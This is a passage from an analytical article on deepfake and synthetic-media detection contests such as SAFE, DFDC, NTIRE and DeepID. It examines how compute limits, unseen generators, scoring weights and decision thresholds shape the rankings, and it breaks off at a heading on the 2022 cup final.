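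Running faster than the time limit requires usually doesn't improve an entry's rank. Trapeznikov and colleagues name computational efficiency as one of the aims of the SAFE audio contest, but they ranked teams by balanced accuracy alone.

The difference affects how much a detector costs to run. To check a million images a day at the speeds measured in the 2022 cup, a company would need about two GPUs for FAU's detector and more than six for Megatron's. Ant International's would need about five A100s, each with at least 78 GB of memory. Winning under a limit on time and hardware shows that a detector was the most accurate entry within that limit, but not that it is the cheapest to run or more accurate than larger detectors that could not enter.

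### The case for having no limit

Contests without limits on time or hardware can show how accurate detectors become with more computing power. Ant International compared several large pre-trained models before choosing one with 7 billion parameters, and reported that larger models and higher-resolution images consistently improved results. It could not have entered such a detector in a contest with a 16 GB limit. Entrants in the SAFE audio contest worked under that limit, so a larger detector might do better than the top balanced accuracy of 0.87 on unaltered speech.

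Some users can also work with a slow detector. A newsroom or court with one disputed recording can wait an hour for an answer, while a social network that checks every upload needs answers much faster. A detector that needs too much computation now may become practical as hardware improves, or its builders may be able to distil it into a smaller one.

However, an uncapped ranking reflects a team's budget as well as the quality of its method. In NTIRE, Shallow Real used a single, smaller model and almost matched the leaders on unaltered images, but fell far behind on transformed ones. The leaders' extra computation may have made their methods more robust to compression and blur, but the teams' training data and methods also differed, so the results cannot show whether it did.

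Organisers can get much of the benefit of both approaches by setting a generous limit and publishing each entry's running time and peak memory, measured on the same machine. Readers could then apply their own limit and see which detector comes first. The NTIRE organisers re-ran the final models to verify the scores and could have timed them in the same runs.

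## How much accuracy is lost on generators a detector has never seen?

The winner of the Video and Image Processing Cup lost 13 points on undisclosed generators, though part of that loss may have come from a change in the real photographs. Two large video contests, held five years apart, are better known as evidence about unseen generators, but neither isolates their effect, and the later one tested only 13 generators.

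### Facebook's contest of 2019 and 2020

Facebook opened its Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle in December 2019, with $1 million in prizes. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, entrants received 119,154 ten-second clips of paid actors, 100,000 of them fakes made with four face-swapping methods. The public test had 4,000 clips of other actors and included fakes from a fifth method, StyleGAN. The hidden test had 10,000 clips, half from Facebook's recordings of further actors and half real and fake videos from the internet. The 2,114 teams that took part submitted code.

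Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the leading model on the public test was 82.56% accurate there, and that the eventual winner, by Selim Seferbekov, was 65.18% accurate on the hidden test. These are different entries, so the 17-point gap is not the accuracy lost by one detector. Seferbekov had ranked fourth on the public test, but Meta did not give his accuracy there. The next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public test.

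It is also unclear what the two figures measure. Facebook AI's page for the dataset calls the same numbers average precision, which summarises precision over all decision thresholds and is not the share of correct answers.

The official ranking used log loss, which is safer to compare. For each clip, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the right answer, and the score is the average loss over all clips. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693.

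| Team | Rank on public test | Hidden test: Facebook's recordings | Hidden test: internet clips | Whole hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.198 | 0.661 | 0.428 |
| WM | 37 | 0.179 | 0.681 | 0.428 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.435 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 | 0.435 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 | 0.437 |

All five detectors did well on Facebook's own recordings. On the internet clips, the winner, Seferbekov, barely beat answering 0.5 for every clip, and NTechLab, the best of the five on Facebook's recordings, did worse than that. Seferbekov won because its score on the internet clips was the best of the five.

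The log losses also limit how accurate the winner can have been on the internet half of the hidden test. With a threshold of 0.5, every wrong answer adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so the winner's average loss of 0.198 on Facebook's recordings means it misjudged at most 0.198/0.693, or 29%, of them. If 65.18% is its accuracy on the whole test, its accuracy on the internet half was at most 59%.

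The detectors could still recognise some internet fakes. The best AUC on those clips was 0.734, which Facebook's researchers took as proof that a detector trained on their data can generalise to real deepfakes, but Meta's announcement of the results called the problem unsolved. Both descriptions fit a detector that ranks fakes above real clips fairly often but gives confident wrong answers about many clips.

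It is unknown how much of the accuracy loss came from unseen generators. The organisers made the fakes in their half of the hidden test with methods also used in the training data. Their only held-out generator, StyleGAN, appeared in the public test. In the internet half, the generators changed, but so did the people, cameras, editing and compression. The five winners had tuned their networks only on Facebook's clips, so all these changes were new to their detectors at once.

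### The SAFE video challenge of 2025

Trapeznikov and colleagues released no data for their 2025 contest on synthetic video, though they pointed entrants to public datasets. Twelve teams made more than 600 submissions over 90 days.

The organisers collected 1,064 real clips, about 50 from each of 21 sources, including wildlife cameras, drones, lectures, dance videos, dashcams and film from before the digital age. They removed the sound and cut the clips to between five and ten seconds, about the length of the fakes.

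The fakes came from 13 generators, with 100 from each. Ten of the generators used the same 100 prompts, each made from a real clip. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret video, picked a clear frame from the clip and described the action, and each generator turned the frame and description into a new video. These fakes therefore showed the same kinds of scene as the real clips, and differences in score between the ten generators do not come from the subjects of their videos.

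The organisers put the other three sources, which were of a different kind, in the private group. Hunyuan-Avatar animates a person to match a sound recording, Cosmos-Drive-Dreams produces driving scenes, and PhysicalAI is a collection of simulated indoor workspaces that look like computer graphics.

During the contest, teams saw scores for six unnamed generators. The table gives the AUC on each generator for three teams whose training data the organisers describe. GRIP-UNINA is from the University of Naples Federico II, ISPL-Realynx from Politecnico di Milano and DASH from Sungkyunkwan University.

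| Generator | Group | Published mean, top five teams | Recalculated mean | GRIP-UNINA | ISPL-Realynx | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | public | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Wan 2.1 | public | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| PixVerse 4.5 | public | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Kling 2.0 | public | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Hunyuan | public | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
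| FramePack | public | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Runway Gen-4 Turbo | private | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Cosmos-Drive-Dreams | private | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Vidu 2.0 | private | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Video-01 | private | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Hunyuan-Avatar | private | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Seedance 1 Pro | private | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
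| PhysicalAI | private | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The published means average 0.94 for the public generators and 0.84 for the private ones, but for several private generators the published mean does not match the five teams' own scores. The "recalculated" column averages those scores, and in it the hardest generators are Video-01 and Hunyuan-Avatar instead of PhysicalAI. The gap between public and private generators hardly changes, at 0.11 instead of 0.10.

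GRIP-UNINA came first, with an overall AUC of 0.93. The organisers' baseline, an existing detector trained on older video generators, reached 0.74.

### Was the generalisation surprisingly good?

Trapeznikov and colleagues think so, and their best evidence is DASH. The only fakes it trained on came from Wan 2.2, a close relative of one test generator, yet its AUC was at least 0.91 on all six public generators and 0.99 on Runway Gen-4. GRIP-UNINA and the baseline each trained on four generators, none of them in the test, so the 0.19 gap between them must come from something other than the number of training generators or overlap with the test generators.

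DASH scored 0.62 on two of the private generators, Video-01 and Hunyuan-Avatar, which is not far above guessing. ISPL-Realynx, which had trained on more than 45 generators, scored 0.96 and 0.95 on them. Between the public and private generators, the average score fell by 0.02 for ISPL-Realynx, 0.09 for GRIP-UNINA and 0.14 for DASH. It fell even more for LEmma, which came from the same laboratory as DASH and used a very similar method. The teams that had trained on fewer generators lost more accuracy. However, ISPL-Realynx's training data overlapped slightly with the test, so its detector may have already been trained on some of these generators.

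The organisers released no fakes from either the public or the private generators, so the gap of 0.10 does not measure the loss on unseen generators. Five of the six public generators were as new to DASH as the private ones. The groups differed in that teams got feedback only on the public one, and the organisers had put their three unusual sources in the private one.

Feedback from the public scores probably explains a small part of the drop in accuracy. Teams made about 50 submissions each, and keeping the luckiest of that many equally good entries would raise the public AUC by roughly 0.02 at most. A team could gain more by redesigning its detector in response to the scores, but it did not know which generators the scores covered.

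The unusual sources also explain some of the gap. Without them, the four remaining private generators have a published average of 0.86, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. The organisers attribute the low score for Seedance 1 Pro, one of the four, to its being newer than most of the other generators.

The headline figure of 0.93 is inflated because it includes the public data. GRIP-UNINA averaged 0.89 on the private generators alone, slightly below ISPL-Realynx's 0.91.

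Real footage also caused failures. When the organisers compared the fakes with real dashcam clips only, ISPL-Realynx's AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing, while DASH's was 0.95. The dashcam clips had a low frame rate and an older type of compression that no other source used.

### Thirteen generators are a small sample

The contest's 2,364 clips provide only 13 observations of how detectors perform on unseen generators, because clips from the same generator share its traces. If a detector misses some of the 100 clips from one generator, it will probably miss many of the others.

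The uncertainty of the gap follows from how much the scores vary within each group. The standard deviation of the published means is 0.046 across the six public generators and 0.086 across the seven private ones. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

√(0.046²/6 + 0.086²/7) ≈ 0.04.

The gap of 0.10 is about two and a half times its standard error. A 95% confidence interval, widened to allow for the small sample, runs from about 0.01 to 0.18. Private generators were probably harder, but the data are consistent with either a trivial difference or a very large one.

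A cruder check, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, compares each public generator with each private one. The public generator was easier to detect in 34 of the 42 pairs. If the organisers had assigned the 13 generators to the two groups at random, a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 7% of the time.

Treating every clip as an independent observation gives a standard error of only about 0.01, which makes the gap look firmly established. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same mistake in language model tests where several questions refer to one passage of text. A group of questions counts as a single observation if the model's results within it are perfectly correlated, and each question counts separately if the results are unrelated. Most real tests fall between these extremes, so the usual formula gives an interval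 that is too narrow.

Whether to group clips by generator depends on what the score is for. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that the adjustment is right when the groups are a sample from a larger population. A company that only wants to know how well it can detect Veo 2 can treat Veo 2 clips as its sample, but estimating accuracy on next year's generators requires treating each generator as one draw from a larger population.

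Even 0.04 is optimistic for that second purpose, because the organisers chose popular, high-quality generators and added three unusual sources, rather than drawing generators at random. A 2025 sample also cannot include later generators. The standard formulas are unreliable with so few observations, a problem that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes for small and grouped tests of language models.

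More clips would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be about 0.035 with unlimited clips from the same 13 generators. To bring it down to 0.02, the organisers would need about 24 generators in each group.

Comparisons between teams also depend on which generators are tested. On the seven private generators, ISPL-Realynx beat DASH by 0.10 on average, with a standard error of 0.07, but the difference ranged from +0.34 on Video-01 to −0.21 on PhysicalAI. The apparent advantage of training on 45 generators instead of one could disappear on a different set of seven. ISPL-Realynx led GRIP-UNINA by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.02, so the two are effectively tied.

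Researchers commonly average scores over generators, as *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) does, which at least stops one generator with many images from dominating. That study calculates some of its confidence intervals by resampling source photographs together with all the fakes made from them. These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of photographs but not from the choice of generators.

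Adding generators to a test helps only if they differ from each other and from those used in training. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) tests video detectors on 29 held-out entries from three public benchmarks, more than twice as many as SAFE had. But the paper warns that a held-out entry may not come from a new family of generators, and Gen-3, Kling-1.0 and Pika-1.0 are listed as both training generators and held-out entries. The test therefore has fewer than 29 independent observations.

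### A new version or a new kind of fake

An average over unseen generators combines results on close relatives of the training generators with results on fakes made in quite different ways. DASH's results on unseen generators range from 0.62 to 0.99, so a single figure for the loss describes few of them well.

A generator's age is a poor guide to how much it will differ from the ones a detector was trained on. *SynthForensics* (2026) trained detectors on video that five text-to-video models generated from scratch. The detectors generalised well to newer generators but failed badly on older deepfakes, in which software alters a face in a real recording. MaryTTS, the old speech program in ASVspoof 5, is a similar case.

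*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested leading deepfake detectors on 2,420 synthetic clips from seven recent video generators and 271 real clips, all showing one person speaking in public. The detectors performed close to chance. People did better, recognising 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.64.

The contrast with SAFE's 0.93 is large, but the two tests differ in more than their generators. SAFE's entrants had three months of feedback and built their detectors for fully synthetic video. A detector trained mainly on face swaps relies on signs of a pasted face, which a clip generated from scratch doesn't have. Some of the failure on *DF26* may therefore come from using detectors on a kind of fake they were not designed for.

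### New generators and altered files

The two SAFE video tasks separate the effect of new generators from the effect of processing. In Task 1, the organisers left the fakes as the generators produced them, so processing cannot explain the gap between public and private generators. In Task 2, they applied 14 kinds of processing to one fixed set of clips, so any drop from the untouched versions cannot be due to new generators.

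The set was small, with 78 fake clips (six from each generator) and 84 real clips (four from each source). The organisers processed real and fake clips the same way, which they had not done in their audio contest. The table gives the average AUC of the top five teams.

| Processing | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Changed speed, enlarging or added text | 0.83 |
| Added border or frame interpolation | 0.82 |
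| Motion blur | 0.81 |
| H.265 compression or shrinking | 0.79 |
| Colour correction | 0.78 |
| H.264 or AV1 compression | 0.77 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.74 |
| Added noise | 0.72 |
| Refilming from a screen with another camera | 0.62 |

Compressing a clip again with H.264, one of the most common video formats, lowered accuracy by 0.11, about the same as the gap between public and private generators. Refilming lowered it by 0.26. ISPL-Realynx fell to 0.51 on refilmed clips, and no team scored above 0.67 on them.

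With so few clips, one team's AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the exact order of the middle rows means little. The finding that processing makes detection less accurate is much more certain, because all 14 kinds of processing lowered the average on the same clips. Six clips per generator are too few to show whether processing does more harm to fakes from unfamiliar generators.

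The kind of error also varied. Noise mainly made detectors miss fakes, probably because it made synthetic clips resemble real footage, which contains natural noise. Contrary to the organisers' expectation, refilming made detectors flag more real clips as synthetic. This matters for anyone who checks footage recorded from a television or phone.

### Which training choices went with good transfer?

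Trapeznikov and colleagues name two practices that the leading teams shared. The first was to take a large vision model already trained on many ordinary images, usually DINOv2, and train it further to detect fakes. The organisers write that all the top teams used DINOv2, but their summary of methods lists a different network, EfficientNet, for ISPL-Realynx, which came second.

The other habit was to make extra training fakes with an autoencoder, which compresses a clip into a compact code and then uses a decoder to rebuild the clip from it. Many video generators also produce such a code and pass it to a decoder. Running a real clip through the autoencoder gives a near-perfect copy that contains the decoder's traces. The original and the copy have the same subject and style, so a detector trained on both has to learn the traces to tell them apart.

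The contest cannot show that either technique caused the good results. Every leading team that described its method used an autoencoder, so they can't be compared with a similar team that didn't. The organisers have details for only four teams, two of them from the same laboratory, and the weaker teams may have used the same techniques. The baseline used neither, but it also differed in its training clips and design.

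Better evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind GRIP-UNINA's entry. They trained a detector on fakes from one generator, Pyramid Flow, and tested it on four others, adding one technique at a time to the same DINOv2 network.

| Training fakes | Mean AUC | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
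| Pyramid Flow clips, with ordinary blurring, resizing and compression | 0.947 | 0.71 |
| The same, plus real clips re-encoded by Pyramid Flow's autoencoder | 0.976 | 0.88 |
| The same, plus wavelet replacement | 0.987 | 0.92 |

Wavelet replacement splits a fake clip into bands of coarse and fine detail and replaces some of them, mostly the coarse ones, with the same bands from the matching real clip. The detector then has to rely on fine diagonal patterns, which video compression damages least.

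Training on re-encoded clips raised balanced accuracy by 17 points but AUC by only three. The detector already ranked most fakes above most real clips, and the new training mainly moved its scores to the correct side of the 0.5 threshold. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points on each of the four test generators, so the standard error of the average gain is only about one point, and four generators are enough to show the effect.

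The same researchers also compared pre-trained models. Trained on the same data, DINOv2 and CLIP, another general-purpose vision model, both reached an AUC of 0.987, but DINOv2's balanced accuracy was 0.92 and CLIP's was 0.82. When the researchers left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of it, its AUC fell to 0.86. A large pre-trained model therefore does not transfer well unless the team retrains it thoroughly. The comparison does not measure the benefit of pre-training itself, because all the networks were pre-trained.

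The evidence on how many generators to train on is mixed. DeMamba, another group's detector trained on ten generators, had a balanced accuracy of 0.96 on eight generators from 2022 and 2023 and 0.70 on seven from 2024 and 2025. Corvi and colleagues retrained it on a single recent generator, Pyramid Flow, which raised its score on the recent generators to 0.76 but lowered it on the older ones to 0.80, leaving it less accurate overall.

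In *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) directly tested how the number of training generators affects detection, using images instead of video. They collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators and trained detectors on different numbers of generators while keeping the total number of images fixed. Detection of unseen generators improved as the number rose, even though the added generators all worked in a similar way, and it improved most on test generators of a quite different design. This supports ISPL-Realynx's approach and weakens the suggestion from DASH's result that one generator is enough. The two findings are compatible if re-encoding real clips supplies some of the variety that extra generators would.

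GRIP-UNINA's results show how much the estimated loss depends on the choice of test generators. In the developers' experiment, the method had a mean AUC of 0.987 on four generators it had not been trained on. The team's SAFE entry, which was trained on more generators and combined several models, averaged 0.98 on the contest's six public generators and 0.89 on its seven private ones.

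## How does the scoring rule decide who wins?

GRIP-UNINA won the SAFE video contest, but ISPL-Realynx did slightly better on the private generators alone. Organisers who want a single ranking must decide how much weight to give familiar and unfamiliar material. They must also decide whether entrants have to label every item real or fake, or may return a score and let someone else set the decision threshold.

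### Two test sets, one ranking

DeepID, the 2025 contest on forged identity documents, shows how much the first decision can matter. Korshunov and colleagues ran every detector on two test sets, one with 1,385 images of imaginary cards like those in the training data and the other with 20,000 images of real documents from the identity verification company PXL Vision. Entrants never received any of the PXL Vision images. More than 100 participants registered, 26 teams submitted containers that the organisers could evaluate, and six teams beat the baseline detector, TruFor.

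*FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), which describes the dataset, reports that the test set of imaginary cards had 300 genuine scans of new cards and 1,085 forgeries. Entrants already knew the style of these cards, and the organisers made 786 of the forgeries by altering scans that entrants had as genuine training examples. The real documents, by contrast, had unfamiliar designs, and people had photographed them with hand-held cameras.

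The organisers calculated an F1 score on each set and combined them as 0.3 × imaginary cards + 0.7 × real documents, to give the harder set more weight. The table shows the official result and what the same entries would have scored with other weights, based on the full ranking on the DeepID website.

| Team | Imaginary cards | Real documents | Weights 0.1 / 0.9 | Weights 0.2 / 0.8 | Weights 0.3 / 0.7 (official) | Weights 0.7 / 0.3 |
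|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.991 | 0.719 | 0.746 | 0.773 | **0.801** | **0.909** |
| Incode | 0.868 | 0.753 | 0.765 | **0.776** | 0.788 | 0.834 |
| AG | 0.958 | 0.711 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.884 |
| UAM-Biometrics | 0.712 | **0.788** | **0.781** | 0.773 | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| TruFor (baseline) | 0.807 | 0.662 | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.763 |
| VISION | 0.571 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.715 | 0.697 | 0.625 |

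Sunlight won, and UAM-Biometrics, which had the best score on real documents, came fourth. The official weights are 0.7 for the real documents and 0.3 for the imaginary cards, so a point on the real documents counts as much as about 2.3 points on the imaginary cards. UAM-Biometrics led Sunlight by 0.069 on the real documents but trailed it by 0.279 on the imaginary cards, about four times as much.

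If w is the weight on the imaginary cards, two teams tie when w/(1 − w) equals one team's lead on the real documents divided by the other's lead on the imaginary cards. That ratio is 0.035/0.156 for UAM-Biometrics and Incode, so they tie at w = 0.18, and 0.034/0.123 for Incode and Sunlight, so they tie at w = 0.22. UAM-Biometrics therefore wins when w is below about 0.18, Incode wins between about 0.18 and 0.22, and Sunlight wins above that. In the localisation track, UAM-Biometrics would have overtaken Sunlight at a weight of about 0.20.

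These are the winners from the final table, which lists one entry per team. Under a different formula, teams would have tuned their detectors differently and might have had other versions in the table. The leaderboard showed their scores on both sets every day, so they could see how much each change helped.

The real documents also had less influence on the ranking than their official 70% weight suggests. Among the four leading teams, scores differed by up to 0.28 on the imaginary cards and 0.08 on the real documents. After weighting, the imaginary cards could separate these teams by up to 0.084, and the real documents by only 0.054. A test that every team finds hard tends to produce similar scores, so it has little effect on the ranking unless organisers give it a very large weight. DeepID's real documents included forgeries with blended edges and text from a generator tuned on the documents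 themselves. Korshunov and colleagues report that no detector did better than chance on these.

A company that checks real documents should care mainly about the second column of scores, which suggests it should have started with UAM-Biometrics. It would also have been interested in VISION, which came third on the real documents but tenth overall. The imaginary cards should still count for something. The organisers could publish them after the contest, so other researchers can repeat that half of the test. UAM-Biometrics also scored below the baseline on them, so its advantage may not extend to other kinds of document.

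### Other ways to combine the results

The open competition of the 2022 Video and Image Processing Cup gave a weight of 0.7 to accuracy on the generators named in advance and 0.3 to accuracy on the undisclosed ones, the reverse of DeepID's weights. The Cup's weighting suits a contest for undergraduates, who had training images for the named generators, better than a search for a detector to deploy. Under that weighting, UAM-Biometrics would have finished below the baseline in DeepID.

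In the cup, the weights made little difference to the order of the top three. Megatron was the most accurate on both test sets, so it would have led with any weights. Its combined score was 92.1, against 85.5 for FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg and 84.6 for Sherlock. Swapping the weights would have cut its lead over FAU from 6.6 points to 3.5. FAU would have stayed ahead of Sherlock unless the weight on the known generators was above 0.88.

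Gushchin and colleagues gave the public and private tests equal weight in the NTIRE 2026 contest on AI-generated images. This only put MICV ahead of Ant International, which would have won by 0.0004 on the private test alone. Ranking teams only on transformed images mattered more. Shallow Real came last of the nine published teams, but would have been sixth if unaltered images had counted equally.

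In the other NTIRE contest, on photographs of faces, AntInternational came third because Hopf and colleagues ranked the top seven teams by the private test alone. It would have come second if they had given the public test a weight above about 0.29, but they had a good reason to ignore that test, because entrants could have trained on it.

Organisers can check how much their scoring formula affects the result before they announce a winner. *How to Host a Data Competition* describes hosts who asked subject experts for initial weights, adjusted them until the ranking matched the experts' priorities, and then tried other weights to see whether the leading entries stayed on top. If DeepID's organisers had done this, they would have found that Sunlight still won with any higher weight on imaginary cards, but not with that weight cut by a third.

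*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) tests how much the ranking of 11 teams depended on the way their planning and execution scores were combined. The organisers recalculated the ranking for every weighting of the two scores, and also changed the numerical scale of one component. The official winner stayed first only in a narrow range around the published settings. Across all the settings, the average Kendall's tau between the official and alternative rankings was 0.61, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. This means that, on average, about 80% of pairs of teams kept their order. The organisers advise other contests to put all components on a common scale before adding them up, or to publish a check of this kind with the ranking.

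*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) recalculated the results of 2015 contests in which programs outlined structures in medical images. In some, a slight change to the error measure made the worst program the winner, or a different way of averaging over test cases changed almost every team's rank.

### A score for detecting nothing

The F1 scores in DeepID have another weakness. The organisers calculated separate F1 scores for the forged and genuine cards, then averaged the two, weighting each by its number of cards. Since 78% of the imaginary cards were forged, the F1 score for forged cards had 78% of the weight.

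A program that marks every card as forged gets an F1 of 0.879 for the forged cards and 0 for the genuine ones, which gives a weighted average of 0.688. Two teams, UNJ and Asmodeus, have exactly this score on the imaginary cards. Both also scored 0.655 on the real documents, so their programs almost certainly marked everything as forged there too. They finished 11th and 12th, ahead of 13 other teams.

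A program that rejects every customer is useless, so its score is a better reference point than zero for judging the others. On the real documents, such a program would score 0.655. The baseline was barely better at 0.662, while Sunlight scored 0.719 and UAM-Biometrics 0.788. If the organisers had averaged the two F1 scores with equal weight, the program that rejects everyone would have scored 0.44 on the imaginary cards.

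### When the threshold is in the wrong place

A detector whose scores shift on new material can keep a high AUC while its balanced accuracy and F1 fall.

In the Video and Image Processing Cup, the order of the leading teams depended on whether they were ranked by accuracy or AUC. On the undisclosed generators, Megatron was more accurate than FAU, but FAU had the higher AUC. Megatron led in accuracy by only 63 images out of 5,000, so the two detectors were closely matched. Still, Cozzolino and colleagues concluded that entrants need to set the threshold properly, and that this depends on the data they use to check their detectors before submission.

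DeepID's organisers fixed the threshold at 0.5 for everyone. An entrant could raise or lower all of its detector's scores to suit that threshold, but few seem to have done so successfully. Korshunov and colleagues found that every leading detector except Sunlight's needed a different threshold to do well on the imaginary cards.

A poor threshold lowered the baseline's accuracy. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov and colleagues report that TruFor had an AUC of 0.935 on the imaginary cards but a balanced accuracy of only 0.659 at the 0.5 threshold. That balanced accuracy and its F1 of 0.807 imply that it caught about 96% of the forgeries but also rejected about 64% of the genuine cards. Its AUC was above 0.99 on forgeries with altered text, so a better threshold would have accepted nearly all the genuine cards and still caught nearly all of those forgeries. On face swaps its AUC was only 0.56, so no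 threshold could have separated them well from genuine cards.

Another detector, MMFusion, had a slightly higher AUC than TruFor, at 0.944, but a much lower balanced accuracy, at 0.551, so which one is better depends on the measure. The researchers also tried choosing each threshold on separate, familiar cards so that 10% of forgeries would get through. These thresholds were far too strict for the test cards. TruFor let through 5% of the forgeries but rejected 62% of the genuine cards, and MMFusion let through 4% and rejected 48%.

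This casts doubt on some of the small differences in DeepID's ranking. Hardik and Reagvis, the last two teams above the baseline, did not retrain TruFor. They combined its score with simple checks, such as whether the fonts matched, and beat it by 0.007 and 0.003 overall. On the real documents they gained almost nothing or lost slightly. Adding other scores shifts a detector's output relative to 0.5, so part of their gain on the imaginary cards may have come from 0.5 happening to be a better threshold for the combined score.

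*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison by several of the NTIRE organisers, supports the same conclusion. It tested detectors trained on the same images against sets of increasing difficulty. From the validation set to the hardest set, the average share of fakes caught at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 72% to 45%, while the average share of real images wrongly flagged stayed at 16%. The detectors also got worse at ranking, with the average AUC falling from 0.87 to about 0.75, but this does not fully explain why they caught fewer fakes. One detector, LASTED, had an AUC of 0.81 on the hardest set but caught only 12% of the fakes, because it gave nearly all real and fake images a score below 0.5.

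On that set, the F1 and AUC rankings had a correlation of only 0.35. DMID had the best AUC, at 0.92, but came fifth on F1, with 0.63. EFFORT came second on F1, with 0.68, although it flagged 59% of the real images as fake. The researchers weighted real and fake images equally, which removes the distortion in DeepID's formula, but F1 still doesn't count real images that a detector correctly passes, so a program that flagged every image would score 0.67 and beat DMID.

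### Can one number repair the threshold?

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* that detectors miss fakes because they learn superficial traces of the fakes in their training data and treat an image without those traces as real. Fakes from a new generator lack some of the traces, so their scores fall, while the scores of real images stay roughly the same.

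Their remedy is to convert each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and add the same constant to every logit. A logit is 0 when p is 0.5 and negative when p is lower. Suppose a new generator's fakes score about 0.2 and real images about 0.05. Their logits are −1.39 and −2.94. Adding 2 gives 0.61 and −0.94, which convert back to scores of about 0.65 and 0.28, on the correct sides of 0.5. The order of the images stays the same, so the AUC does not change.

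Yang and colleagues choose the constant using a small sample of the new material. If the sample has labels, they pick the value that gives the fewest errors; otherwise they estimate it from the distribution of scores. The mathematical argument assumes that all the new fakes have shifted by roughly the same amount. That is plausible for one new generator, but a contest's test set mixes many, and a constant that suits one may be wrong for another.

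If the repair works, ranking by AUC is reasonable because it measures what a user cannot easily fix. Hopf and colleagues chose AUC to avoid the problems of calibrating detectors for unseen test sets. Under a fixed threshold, a team with a better detector could lose because the team had calibrated it poorly for material they had never seen.

The SAFE organisers ranked teams by balanced accuracy. To match real use, they required entrants to label every item as real or generated, using a threshold the entrants chose themselves. Someone checking a single recording needs an answer, and a score of 0.4 doesn't give one without a threshold. Entrants also had to submit a score for each item so the organisers could calculate the AUC.

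In SAFE's video contest, the two measures gave almost the same order. The table uses the unaltered videos of Task 1.

| Team | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Fakes caught | Real videos passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP-UNINA | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| ISPL-Realynx | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| DASH | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LEmma | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Truebees | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

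The agreement may be due to feedback. SAFE's entrants had 90 days of scores on part of the test data and could adjust their thresholds until balanced accuracy stopped rising. The detectors in *REALIS* had no such feedback, and their rankings diverged widely. Most users get no feedback either, so a contest that requires decisions but gives months of feedback tests threshold-setting less severely than it appears to.

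In the audio contest, DMF, a team from Hangzhou Dianzi University, correctly identified 86% of the unaltered fakes but only 49% of the real clips. Its balanced accuracy was 0.67. Trapeznikov and colleagues calculate that a better threshold would have raised it to 0.70, putting the team ahead of JAIST-HIS, which had 0.68. DMF argued that missing a fake is usually worse than a false alarm, whereas balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight.

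Weighting missed fakes more heavily than false alarms could in principle change the winner, but the weighting would have to be very lopsided. ISPL missed 21% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of the real clips, while DMF missed 14% and wrongly flagged 51%. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, DMF scores better only if a missed fake counts more than about 6.6 times as much as a false alarm, which is (0.51 − 0.05)/(0.21 − 0.14). Even then, ISPL could lower its threshold and might win again. If organisers know how much each kind of error harms their users, they can weight the errors accordingly in the scoring rule and let entrants set thresholds to match.

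Where they do not know, they can still collect scores and decisions, as SAFE did, and publish each detector's accuracy at the entrant's threshold alongside the highest accuracy that any threshold would have given on the same data. For DMF, the gap was 0.03. A large gap would mean that the detector needs new examples to set its threshold before it is useful. If even the highest accuracy were low, resetting the threshold would not help.

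A program could also estimate the correction from the unlabelled test items, as Yang and colleagues do, and set its threshold before answering, unless organisers release the items one at a time. This approach would also be possible for a social network that checks millions of uploads, but not for a bank clerk with one passport.

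## What does an invitation-only final add?

Some organisers use the leaderboard only to choose a few teams, then decide the winner in a final for those teams alone. Finalists may have to run their detectors on new data, explain their methods to judges, or both. At other events that look like finals, the organisers have already settled the ranking and the teams only present their work.

### The final of the 2022 cup

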